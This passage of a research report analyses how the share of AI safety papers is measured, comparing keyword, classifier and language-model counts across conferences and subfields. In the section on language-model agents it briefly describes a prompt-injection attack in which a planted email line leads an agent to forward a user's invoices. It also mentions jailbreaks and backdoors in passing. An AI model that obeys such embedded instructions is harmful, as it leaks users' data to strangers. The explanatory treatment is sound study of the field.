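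Both safety and ethics researchers may also neglect some subjects. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the papers of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability, and found priorities much like those of the technical conferences, with false information as the dominant topic. Safety researchers therefore can't assume that ethics researchers are covering deskilling.

### Whether safety displaces ethics

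Leaving social harms to ethics researchers would be a poor plan if safety research were taking their funding and attention. Silva and Oduro say that safety is overshadowing ethics and has shifted political attention from current harms to existential risks.

The conference data show little sign that safety has displaced ethics outright. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share across the ten conferences stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. Ethics papers also did not become more concentrated in ethics conferences, which published 40% of them in 2020–22 and 32% in 2023–25. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Ethics might have grown faster there without competition from safety, but we can't tell from these figures.

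The political claim is harder to test. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call it the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm that AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to turn attention towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

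They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and rules aimed at present harms may also reduce future risks. They concede some trade-offs are possible. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, could reduce discrimination but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so this assessment is not neutral. Some of its evidence is also out of date. Swoboda and colleagues noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Silva and Oduro cite as part of the shift in political priorities.

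In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who encountered stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiment, points out that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Funders with fixed budgets have to choose between grants, so records of what they supported before and after 2023 would test displacement better than surveys of public concern.

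## How safety papers are counted and why the counts disagree

Published estimates of safety's share of AI research range from about 2% to about 12%. The lowest is from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), even though it tried to include everything that people commonly link to AI safety. The AI Safety Research Tracker counted mainly frontier safety papers and found 8.3% in 2026. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords and found about 12% in 2025.

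These figures could all be roughly right. Each team had to choose which papers to collect, what to call safety, how much of each paper to read, how to sort the papers, how central safety had to be, and what total to divide by. Some of these choices can more than double the result.

### Collection and definition

ETO searches for AI articles in a database of over 280 million scholarly articles from every field, while the other counts cover a few conferences. The conference counts also differ in which papers they include. Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including some workshop papers, demos and tutorials. Silva and Oduro excluded these, as well as papers from the datasets and benchmarks tracks. This probably removed some safety papers, since a new test of whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests could easily appear in such a track.

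The effect of the definition is clearest when two teams label the same papers. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers in Roytburg and Miller's dataset to papers in their own by title. Roytburg and Miller had labeled 1,882 of these as safety papers. The table shows where the first stage of Silva and Oduro's sorting put them.

| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of the 1,882 papers | Approximate number |
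|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

The two teams therefore agreed on little more than a quarter of the safety papers, but on 81% of the 2,091 ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller's definition includes robustness and interpretability for all kinds of models, which explains most of the papers that the other team put in the reliability class. If Silva and Oduro had counted that class as safety, agreement would have risen to 58%.

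That still leaves almost a third in general machine learning. According to Silva and Oduro, these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. Their example is conservative reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tends to avoid actions its training data doesn't cover. Someone who builds robots might reasonably call some of this work safety research.

Roytburg and Miller's method probably also missed many papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Silva and Oduro's safety class held 3,172 papers at that stage, and only about 680 of them were among the 4,317 matched papers. Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, but even without any papers from that year, Silva and Oduro's class would have held roughly 1,500.

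A definition also needs rules for borderline cases, and these rules can affect the trend as well as the total. Silva and Oduro classify attacks on image classifiers as reliability research but attacks on large language models as safety research. They count a method for training a model without exposing private data as ethics, but an attack that extracts such data from a language model as safety. A researcher who moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would therefore enter the safety count, although a broad definition would have included her all along. Some of the growth in frontier safety must come from such moves.

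### What the classifier reads

Most of these counts rely on titles and abstracts, which takes little work but can lead to errors. Such a count would miss a paper on a new robot controller that reports careful tests for collisions but doesn't mention them in its abstract. It might also include a paper that presents safer AI as its goal in the first sentence of the abstract but measures only accuracy.

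Reading the whole paper would help with both problems. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model a paper's abstract, methods and results, and asks it to rate from 1 to 10 how much the abstract overclaims. A similar comparison could show how many papers that promise safety also test for it.

### How each method goes wrong

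Keyword searches miscount papers when a word has several meanings. "Alignment" can mean making an AI system follow human values or lining up two pictures of the same thing, which is also called image registration. "Bias" can be social or statistical. Chalkidis and Søgaard's published word list includes "risk" and "nuclear", but machine-learning papers often discuss "empirical risk", a model's average error on its training data, and the "nuclear norm", a measure of the size of a matrix. They used more specific terms for the conference papers and adjusted them after looking at the results, but did not check the final matches by hand. They considered this adequate because they wanted general trends, not precise numbers.

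Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics, on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety keywords matched 68 of the 75 safety papers (91%), but also 41% of the others. The 91% is probably too high, because the safety papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The 41% is probably also higher than it would be in ordinary use, since only 13% of the NeurIPS papers in the full collection matched either list. Roytburg and Miller then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every paper that matched a keyword, and it rejected almost half of them.

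Searching for an exact phrase avoids many false matches but misses most of the field. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025. ETO's total for six of those years is more than 70 times as large. A paper on defending image classifiers against attack, for example, may never use either phrase. This method is also the most vulnerable to relabelling, because it measures how often people use the phrase.

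A trained classifier can recognise combinations of words that no one would think to list, but it can also learn the mistakes in its examples. ETO trained its classifier on labels produced by rough rules, and accepted only rules that were right at least 74% of the time. If several rules share a mistake, the classifier can learn it as part of the definition. A classifier trained before "jailbreak" became common also has to recognise papers on jailbreaks from other words.

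Language models handle context much better. Given a written definition and an abstract, they can usually distinguish a paper about medical images from one about human values. But small changes in the wording of the instructions can change how they classify borderline papers. Silva and Oduro also ran their models at a setting that allows some randomness, so a second run might classify some of these borderline papers differently.

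Cluster-based methods group papers before deciding which groups are about safety. CSET grouped papers by their citations, which works well for a close-knit speciality but misses safety papers scattered among other subjects. To build *S2ORC Safety*, a dataset of 16,806 papers, matthewkenney grouped papers by the similarity of their text instead. A language model screened whole clusters and then individual papers. A further pass reconsidered papers that looked wrongly excluded, a sensible precaution when one decision can remove a whole cluster.

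Topic models find sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and a person then names each set. The analyst usually has to choose the number of topics, which affects what can be counted. Jailbreaks might have their own topic in a model with 200 topics but be grouped with other work on language models in a model with 20. Azmi and colleagues faced a similar choice when they mapped keywords that occur together. They dropped any keyword that appeared fewer than five times, so a new subject would be missing from the map until its keyword had appeared five times.

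Conferences also ask authors to choose a research area for their own papers, but safety may not have its own category. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* uses a scheme of 62 subfields based on the research areas at ICLR, in which a single category covers both fairness and safety. Earlier papers had no such labels, so a language model assigned them from the abstracts.

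### False alarms when safety papers are rare

A classifier can label almost every paper correctly and still produce a poor list of safety papers. Suppose 300 of 10,000 papers are about safety. The classifier finds 90% of these, or 270, but also wrongly includes 2% of the other 9,700, or 194. It has labelled nearly 98% of the papers correctly, but only 58% of the 464 papers on its list are about safety. It also puts the share of safety papers at 4.6%, when the true share is 3%.

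If *p* is the true share, *s* the fraction of safety papers that the classifier finds and *f* the fraction of other papers that it wrongly includes, then

reported share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

*p* = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.0464 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 3%. But researchers seldom know *f* precisely, and when safety papers are rare, a difference of one percentage point in *f* changes the result more than a much larger difference in *s*.

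False alarms can also make growth look smaller than it is. If the number of safety papers in the example rose from 300 to 800 out of 10,000, the classifier would flag 904. The true share would have grown by a factor of 2.7, but the reported share by only 1.9.

In 2019 the Tracker counted 9 safety papers among 2,701, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly included no more than about 0.3% of papers that year. At the same rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it counted in 2026 would be mistakes. The rate could have risen, since many more abstracts now mention harmful outputs in passing, but it would have to be far higher to explain the growth in its count.

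The keyword count has no such limit. If Chalkidis and Søgaard's search wrongly matched 5% of the 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 800 of the roughly 2,000 papers counted as safety papers would be there by mistake.

### How central safety has to be

Many papers mention safety without being mainly about it. Silva and Oduro handled this in two stages. The first stage, which kept papers when the model was unsure, produced 3,172 safety candidates, or 4.6% of the collection. In the second, a model judged whether safety was a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Excluding papers where safety was a side note removed almost a third of the candidates, leaving 2,182 papers, or 3.1% of the collection.

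As a check on the labels, a second language model, Gemma 4, labeled samples of the papers using the same instructions. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of a paper, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two people each answered yes for 77% of papers at random, both would say yes to about 59% and no to about 5%, so they would agree on nearly 65%.

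Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.46 for the decision about a paper's aim, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.61. This is "moderate" agreement on the usual scale, and the lowest for any label that the final counts depend on. Kappa was 0.89 for the first-stage decision to keep or drop a paper.

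These figures suggest that in most of the disagreements, Gemma kept a paper that the main model dropped. With 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.46, chance agreement must have been (0.85 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 72%. Silva and Oduro's main model passed 77% of the candidates for safety and ethics together, so Gemma must have passed about 90%.

One of the two researchers reviewed 34 of these disagreements and agreed with the stricter main model in 29. This is some evidence that the main model applied the definition as the two researchers intended. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is right, because the reviewer had helped to design the study and read only titles and abstracts.

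Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.79 for the same decision. The count of 2,182 is still less certain than the first-stage figure, and a more lenient judge could have confirmed several hundred more.

Reported kappas also need checking. Roytburg and Miller give a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 for two people who judged 120 of their language model's decisions. But the two agreed on 111 of the 120, or 92.5%, so the figure appears to be raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. If each had accepted about half the papers, the true kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

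### The total to divide by

The total for a conference is the number of accepted papers, but for AI as a whole, someone first has to decide which articles are about AI. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* describes four ways to do this: keywords, labels for fields of study, a classifier trained on preprints, and clusters of related research. Each can produce the same kinds of errors as a method for finding safety papers.

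The definition of AI can affect safety's share of research as much as the definition of safety. If 45,000 of two million AI articles are about safety, the share is about 2.3%. If a stricter definition of AI excluded a million articles that merely apply standard methods to other subjects, and none of them were about safety, the share would double to 4.5%. ETO acknowledges that its methods for linking articles to topics "involve judgment calls".

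A count can also give opposite impressions depending on whether it reports the number of papers or their share of the total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, used keywords to count papers on responsible AI at six conferences. Its definition covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. The number of papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. But at the four general conferences, these papers made up about 8% of all papers in 2025, a share the report describes as flat since 2019.

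Some of its figures change suspiciously fast. The share at AAAI, one of the four, fell from about 13% to 8% in one year. The number of papers from the United States halved, from 788 to 394, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Researchers' interests rarely change so quickly, so a change in the data may be partly responsible.

### Why broad safety can have the smallest share

The table sets out the three estimates that seem to conflict.

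| Count | Papers covered | Years | Definition | Method | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles of all kinds, in English | 2018–2023 | Broad | Trained classifier | About 2% |
| The Tracker | ICLR and ICML | 2026 | Mainly frontier safety | Language model | 8.3% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and language conferences | 2025 | Very broad | Keywords | About 12% |

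Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different years. From 2019 to 2023, nearly the same period as ETO's count, the Tracker found 215 safety papers among 22,661, or 0.9%. Its narrower definition gave a smaller share than ETO's, as one would expect. The Tracker's share is now higher mainly because frontier safety research grew quickly after 2023.

Comparing the Tracker with Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword count is a better way to see the effect of the definition, since both cover leading conferences. In 2022, the safety share was 1% in the Tracker and about 9% in the keyword count. In 2025, it was 6% and 12%. The keyword share was therefore about nine times as large in 2022 but only twice as large in 2025, so no fixed multiplier can convert one count into the other.

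If the keywords matched all the frontier papers, their other matches fell from about 8% of papers to 6%. Older kinds of safety research may have become relatively less common. Researchers may also have moved from topics that count only as broad safety, such as attacks on image classifiers, to similar work on chatbots. The fall could also be an error in the count, since some of the keyword matches are probably mistakes.

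The choice of which papers to count has a large effect on the result because leading conferences publish such a small share of AI research. ETO's 2% implies a total of roughly two million AI articles. The 22,661 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2019 and 2023 would be only about 1% of that total. Even if 12% of them had been about safety, they would have added just over 0.1 percentage points to ETO's figure. A rapid change at these conferences could therefore have almost no effect on a count of all AI research.

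We can't say exactly how much of the remaining gap comes from which papers were collected, because the two counts also use different definitions and methods. Chalkidis and Søgaard's 9% is for 2022, which falls within ETO's period. Running ETO's classifier on the conference papers, or the keyword search on ETO's articles, would separate these effects.

### When two counts agree

The Tracker found a safety share of 6.1% in 2025, and Silva and Oduro found 6.4%. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two projects had used more independent methods. Both use the same four classes under almost the same names, and both rely on DeepSeek models, V4 Flash for the Tracker and V4.1 Flash for Silva and Oduro.

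They also count many of the same papers. For NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2020 to 2025, the Tracker has 41,114 papers and Silva and Oduro have 40,885. The totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023 are identical. These three conferences make up 59% of Silva and Oduro's collection, so a mistake in the definition or in DeepSeek's reading of abstracts would probably affect both results.

Though they agree about the total, the two teams also differ in what they counted. In the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's data, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding models. Both teams found few safety papers in those years, but the difference suggests that they disagreed about which papers on attacks against older models to count as safety research.

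Gemma 4 provides a somewhat better test, since it comes from another family of models. For 98% of papers, it made the same decision as DeepSeek about whether to keep or drop them. It would have kept 12.5% of the collection as safety or ethics, compared with DeepSeek's 12.1%. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model. But both models used the same instructions, so the match is little evidence of whether another definition would give a similar share.

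Counts that use different definitions and methods are a more independent check on the trend. In Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword count, safety's share of papers grew by about a third between 2022 and 2025. Stanford HAI counted 276 papers on security and safety in 2023, 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025. Dividing these numbers by Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences gives shares of 3.2%, 4.4% and 4.0%. Both counts support a rise after 2023, but it is much smaller than the rise in the Tracker or in Silva and Oduro's count, and Stanford HAI's share did not keep growing in 2025. The steep and continuing rise therefore depends on the narrower definition of safety, and perhaps on using language models to apply it.

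## Which subfields study safety

The overall safety share doesn't show which subfields the safety papers come from. Researchers in most parts of AI have safety problems of their own, and many were working on them long before ChatGPT. But much of the recent growth in safety research concerns language models, which have become a far larger part of AI research. The overall safety share could therefore have risen a good deal without any subfield paying more attention to safety.

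### Measuring spread

The concentration ratio compares how common safety is in one subfield with how common it is in AI as a whole:

concentration ratio = safety share of the subfield / safety share of all AI papers

A ratio of 2 means that safety is twice as common in the subfield as in AI generally. Economists use the same calculation to find which goods a country specialises in, and *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) applies it to countries' research on 150 AI topics. By ETO's counts, safety makes up about 3% of AI articles worldwide, 4.5% of American ones and 1.5% of Chinese ones, so the ratio for safety is about 1.5 for the United States and 0.5 for China.

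Normalised entropy describes the spread over all subfields with a single number. If there are *k* subfields and *p*ᵢ is the fraction of safety papers that come from subfield *i*, then

normalised entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *k*

The measure is 1 if every subfield produces the same number of safety papers, and 0 if all safety papers come from one subfield. Suppose three subfields, A, B and C, publish 1,000 papers each.

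| | Safety papers in A | Safety papers in B | Safety papers in C | Overall safety share | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 60 | 60 | 60 | 6% | 1 |
| Uneven spread | 160 | 10 | 10 | 6% | 0.39 |

In the uneven case, A has a concentration ratio of about 2.7, while B and C have ratios of about 0.17.

Entropy can mislead when subfields differ in size. If the three subfields had 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 papers, and 6% of each subfield's papers were about safety, the entropy would be only 0.58 even though safety was equally common in all three, because the largest subfield would produce most of the safety papers. Calculating *p*ᵢ from the subfields' safety shares instead of their numbers of safety papers fixes this. The entropy also depends on how one divides AI into subfields. Merging B and C in the uneven case raises it from 0.39 to 0.50, although the papers are the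 same.

AI research has also become less evenly spread across topics. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and close to 1 when one topic has almost all the papers. The coefficient fell until about 2012 and then rose, and they think the rise may be due to the growing dominance of deep learning. If AI research concentrates on fewer topics, safety research probably will too, so it makes sense to compare the entropy of safety papers with that of all AI papers.

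The main conference counts give results by year, topic or venue, but not by subfield, so their published totals aren't enough to calculate either measure. Evidence on individual subfields is patchier and comes from several kinds of source.

### Language models and agents

Safety research on language models mostly concerns their output. Researchers try to stop models from producing dangerous instructions or made-up facts, and from breaking their rules when users trick them. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted much of this work, partly because students need only a laptop to test a chatbot, which isn't true of a self-driving car.

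The best count is still from Strauss and colleagues, who found that safety and reliability made up 16% of companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of universities'. ETO's figure for AI as a whole is much lower, at 3%, but the two projects' definitions and sources differ too much for the ratio between their figures to be a reliable measure of how concentrated safety research is in generative AI.

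PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About*, a personal analysis of 5,410 posters, gives a rougher count for a whole conference. It linked 2,260 posters to language models and other foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). Of these, 225 (10%) were about safety, jailbreaks or red-teaming, and 503 were about alignment training. For the whole conference, the blog reports only a combined category for safety, alignment and jailbreaks, which has 953 posters.

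If the combined category merges the other two, it includes between 503 and 728 language-model posters, depending on how many belong to both. That is 22% to 32% of language-model posters, compared with 7% to 14% of the rest. The concentration ratio is between 1.3 and 1.8. The true gap is probably wider, because "alignment" in other subfields often means something like matching pictures to captions. The related category of privacy and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model), which is the same in both of the blog's tables, has a ratio of only 1.04.

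An agent can act as well as talk, so its mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise her email, and one message contains the sentence "Forward all invoices to this address." If the agent treats this as an instruction, it may send her invoices to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It became a serious problem when developers connected language models to browsers, email and other tools.

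Research on language-model agents is very new. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 main-track papers at ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2017 to 2025. Their keyword for these agents appeared in 1 paper in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. Including several overlapping keywords brings the 2025 figure to more than 150. Safety seems to have been part of the subject almost from the start, since the review by Li, Fung and colleagues already covers 40 agent-safety benchmarks.

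PIRA Blog found 750 language-model posters at ICLR 2026 that involved agents or tools, and described this work as increasingly similar to security research. But it didn't count how many of the 750 deal with safety. Its larger total of 1,533 agent posters is less useful here, because reinforcement learning researchers call any program that learns by acting an agent.

### Computer vision

In computer vision, safety mostly means recognising things correctly in difficult conditions or under attack. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. The problem later became important in practice because of self-driving cars. Image generators have raised a different concern, since people use them to make fake sexual images of others.

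Computer vision has one of the oldest and largest bodies of broad safety research. CSET's largest safety cluster dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which researchers have studied mainly with images. More recently, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into 324 topics. Of those papers, 20,593 came from the three leading vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV. One of the topics is adversarial attacks and robustness, but it also covers attacks on other kinds of data, and the paper doesn't break the topic down by conference.

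Counts of frontier safety research include almost none of this work. Neither the Tracker nor Silva and Oduro include a vision conference, and Silva and Oduro class attacks on image classifiers as reliability research. Vision could therefore have a high share of safety research under a broad definition and still contribute almost nothing to the rise these two projects found.

That may change as language models enter the subfield. Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers on vision-language models at CVPR in 2020 and about 70 in 2025. Because these models accept pictures as well as text, an attacker can hide a harmful request in an image. If vision's safety share rose for this reason, the cause would be the same as for the rise in language processing.

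### Reinforcement learning and robotics

Much safety research in reinforcement learning deals with unsafe exploration, since a robot that tries a bad move can break its arm or hurt someone. Robots and self-driving cars were the main practical reasons for this work, and the danger became widely known in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

The number of reinforcement learning papers in Khanbayov and Kurban's collection rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew almost as fast, so the subfield's share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Its growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, which Khanbayov and Kurban suggest is partly because developers use reinforcement learning to align language models with people's preferences and to improve the models' reasoning. Anyone counting safety papers in reinforcement learning would have to separate this work from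 work on robots, or they could count the same growth in two subfields.

We can learn less about robotics from the large topic studies. CoRL is the only robotics conference in Xue and colleagues' collection, and its 814 papers make up less than 1% of the total. Zhou and colleagues used a wider range of journals and conferences and found a cluster of eight robotics topics, including robot arms, drones and autonomous vehicles. None of the eight is specifically about safety, but the data end in 2021, and the topic on autonomous vehicles could include many papers on avoiding collisions. The 54 papers on unsafe exploration in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review better show what this research looks like, but not how common it is.

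### Computer security

Security researchers assume that somebody is trying to make a system fail. They had reason to study machine learning well before the chatbot boom, because spammers kept rewording their messages to get past filters trained on earlier spam. Today they also study backdoors, model theft and attacks that extract private training data. Not all their work on AI is safety research, however. For example, using machine learning to detect viruses may protect computers without making AI safer.

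Xue and colleagues' collection includes 1,397 papers from two security conferences, USENIX Security and NDSS. These conferences cover all of computer security, so the number is weak evidence about AI research. The collection has only 36 papers from systems and security conferences in 2025, compared with 479 in 2024, so it can't show a recent trend.

Counting papers at security conferences would also miss much of the relevant work. PIRA Blog linked 334 posters at ICLR 2026, or 6.2%, to backdoors, poisoned training data and similar attacks. A count by venue would credit them all to machine learning, even if security researchers wrote many of them. Measuring the security community's contribution would require checking authors' departments or earlier papers.

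### Medicine and biology

A medical model is safe if it works on the patients who will depend on it, and if staff can tell when not to trust it. A model trained on X-rays from one hospital might learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the disease, and then fail elsewhere. Researchers took up such problems as hospitals began to test these systems on real patients. They also study safety because regulators often want evidence that a medical device is safe before anyone can sell it.

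ETO's database includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine. If safety were as common among them as in AI research as a whole, about 6,000 would be about safety. ETO labels articles by both medicine and safety, so counting those with both labels would show whether the real number is higher or lower. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is a poor substitute for that count because it excluded papers on narrow applications, which probably removed many medical papers.

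Biological models predict or design molecules such as proteins, DNA and drugs, and the main safety concern is misuse. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a model that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it would generate them instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. Related research asks whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon, but that question is more about language models than biological ones.

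Silva and Oduro found only one paper on biological risk among their 2,182 safety papers. Xue and colleagues include molecular and protein design as a topic, and in summarizing it they mention predicting properties and generating designs but not misuse. But both collections consist of computer science conference papers, and biologists often publish in journals, so the body of work on biological risk could be much larger.

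### Growth within subfields and growth of subfields

The overall safety share can rise because subfields pay more attention to safety or because the subfields that already studied it have grown. Let *w* be a subfield's share of all papers and *s* its safety share. The change in the overall safety share is then

Σ (old *w* × change in *s*) + Σ (new *s* × change in *w*)

where the sum with the change in *s* measures growth within subfields, and the sum with the change in *w* measures the effect of their changing sizes.

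Chalkidis and Søgaard found that generative AI grew from about 15% of papers at leading conferences in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. Suppose that throughout this period 12% of generative AI papers and 1% of all other papers were about safety. The overall safety share would have more than doubled, from 0.15 × 12% + 0.85 × 1% = 2.65% in 2022 to 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 1% = 6.5% in 2025, even though the share within each group stayed the same.

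When sizes and safety shares both change, the split between their effects depends partly on the formula. Suppose language research grows from 20% to 50% of papers and its safety share rises from 5% to 10%, while the safety share elsewhere stays at 1%. The overall share then rises 3.7 percentage points, from 1.8% to 5.5%. The formula above attributes 2.7 points, or 73% of the rise, to the growth of language research. An equally valid formula, which uses new sizes and old safety shares, attributes only 1.2 points, or 32%, to it. A careful study should report both results or their average.

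Chalkidis and Søgaard also found that the overall safety share rose from about 9% to 12% over the same years, an increase that could have come about in very different ways.

| Possible history | Generative AI, 2022 | Other papers, 2022 | Generative AI, 2025 | Other papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safety share changes | 16.3% | 7.7% | 16.3% | 7.7% |
| Both rise equally | 9% | 9% | 12% | 12% |
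| One falls and the other rises | 20% | 7.1% | 15% | 9% |

Their data therefore can't rule out that broad safety's share rose only because generative AI grew. A safety share of 16.3% in generative AI is also plausible, since it is close to what Strauss and colleagues found at the companies. To tell whether generative AI's growth explains the whole rise, researchers would need separate yearly counts of safety papers inside and outside generative AI.

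The levels are uncertain too. The same keyword search labelled only about 15% of papers at FAccT, a fairness conference, as safety, although the search was meant to count fairness as safety. Its keywords for generative AI were mostly terms for language models, so it probably missed many papers on image generators.

Generative AI's growing share of papers doesn't easily explain how fast frontier safety has grown. If the proportion of papers about safety stays constant both within generative AI and outside it, safety's overall share can grow by at most the same factor as generative AI's share, and reaches that limit only if all safety papers are about generative AI. By Chalkidis and Søgaard's figures, that factor is 50/15, or about 3.3. In the Tracker, safety's share grew by a factor of 6.3 between 2022 and 2025.

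The comparison is inexact because the Tracker doesn't cover language conferences, where papers on language models were probably already common in 2022. Generative AI may have started from a much lower share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. If its share there grew from 7% to 45%, for example, that 6.4-fold growth alone could explain the whole rise.

In another estimate, based on Khanbayov and Kurban's keywords, papers on language models rose from under 340 in 2022 (3.9% of the total) to 3,720 in 2025 (18.8%), so their share grew by a factor of at least 4.8. From 2023 to 2025, their share grew by a factor of 2.4, while safety's share in the Tracker grew by a factor of 4. This estimate also covers ACL and CVPR, so the same caution applies, but the gap in growth is fairly large.

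If all the Tracker's safety papers were about language models, these figures would mean that safety's share of language-model research rose by about 65% between 2023 and 2025. The true rise could be larger, because some of the earlier safety papers were about other systems. So the most likely explanation is that language-model research grew enormously and the people doing it also became more interested in safety.

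Even if the growth of language-model research explained the whole rise, safety would still be a more common topic in AI research than it used to be. But people who work on robots or medical images might study it no more than before.

Khanbayov and Kurban have released their topic labels for individual papers, and the Tracker's classifications are also public. Matching the two for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS would provide the missing counts without reclassifying any papers.

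### Safety in the topic models

Topic models offer another way to examine how widely safety research has spread, without starting from a definition of safety. Safety papers should form one group if safety is a single speciality, and be scattered across many groups if it has become part of every subfield.

Safety research looks like several specialities with their own vocabularies rather than a single field. Xue and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into numbers that represent its meaning, then used an algorithm to find dense groups of at least 50 similar papers. ChatGPT-5 named and summarised the groups. Of the 20 topics they describe in detail, one is about adversarial attacks and robustness, another about explainable AI, and a third about differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a model reveals about any one person.

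Safety also seems to appear in other topics. Of the remaining 17 topics, 9 have summaries that use the word "robust" or "robustness", including those on robotic grasping and code-writing models. This is weak evidence, because chatbots use the word often and two of the summaries apply it only to evaluation methods.

Like CSET's clusters, the method misses safety work scattered across other topics. It assigns each paper to only one topic, so a paper on how a robot can grasp a knife safely would probably count as robotic grasping.

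Zhou and colleagues used a model that lets a paper belong partly to several topics, then measured how much the topics' authors overlapped. None of their 150 topics has a general safety label. The one on adversarial attacks falls into a central cluster with classification, feature extraction and other basic subjects, whose authors also publish on many topics outside the cluster. So by 2021, people who studied attacks on AI often also worked on its core methods. This fits the view that robustness was ordinary research before the chatbot boom, but it isn't evidence about frontier safety since then.

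The two studies with newer data seem to disagree about growth. Xue and colleagues say that topics on safety and robustness are growing fastest of all. Khanbayov and Kurban describe the growth of robustness as modest and find that the topic has become relatively less prominent. In their ranking of the 20 most popular topics, robustness is seventh and interpretability twelfth, while safety and alignment don't appear.

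Gaps in the data make Xue and colleagues' claim hard to assess. For 2020, they have only 264 papers from a group of five conferences that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, although Khanbayov and Kurban count 3,665 at those three alone. Any topic popular at these conferences will therefore seem to grow sharply in 2021. Their 2025 data are also incomplete, and they chart the growth of safety topics without giving the numbers in the text.

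Safety's absence from Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking is also weak evidence that few papers study it, because their method can split one subject between several labels. For example, "large language model" and "large language models" rank first and second as separate topics. Safety papers may use "jailbreak", "red-teaming", "alignment" or many other terms, and each may be too rare to make the list. The Tracker found 744 safety papers in 2025 at three of the five conferences, more than the roughly 595 with the label "reinforcement learning" at all five.

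The two claims about growth could both be right, because the older term "robustness" may have grown slowly while newer kinds of safety work grew quickly under other names. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its answers, rose from 13 papers in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban found it at three of their five conferences. They argue that the boom in language models sustains this work, because larger and more consequential models create more pressure to understand them. If so, its growth depends on language models, as does much of the other new safety research.

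### Subject areas chosen by authors

Conference records are better data for this question than keyword searches or topic models. OpenReview, the website that manages reviews for ICLR and ICML, publishes the primary subject area that authors chose for each accepted paper. The areas include robotics, reinforcement learning, computer vision and applications to health or biology, so they already divide AI into subfields.

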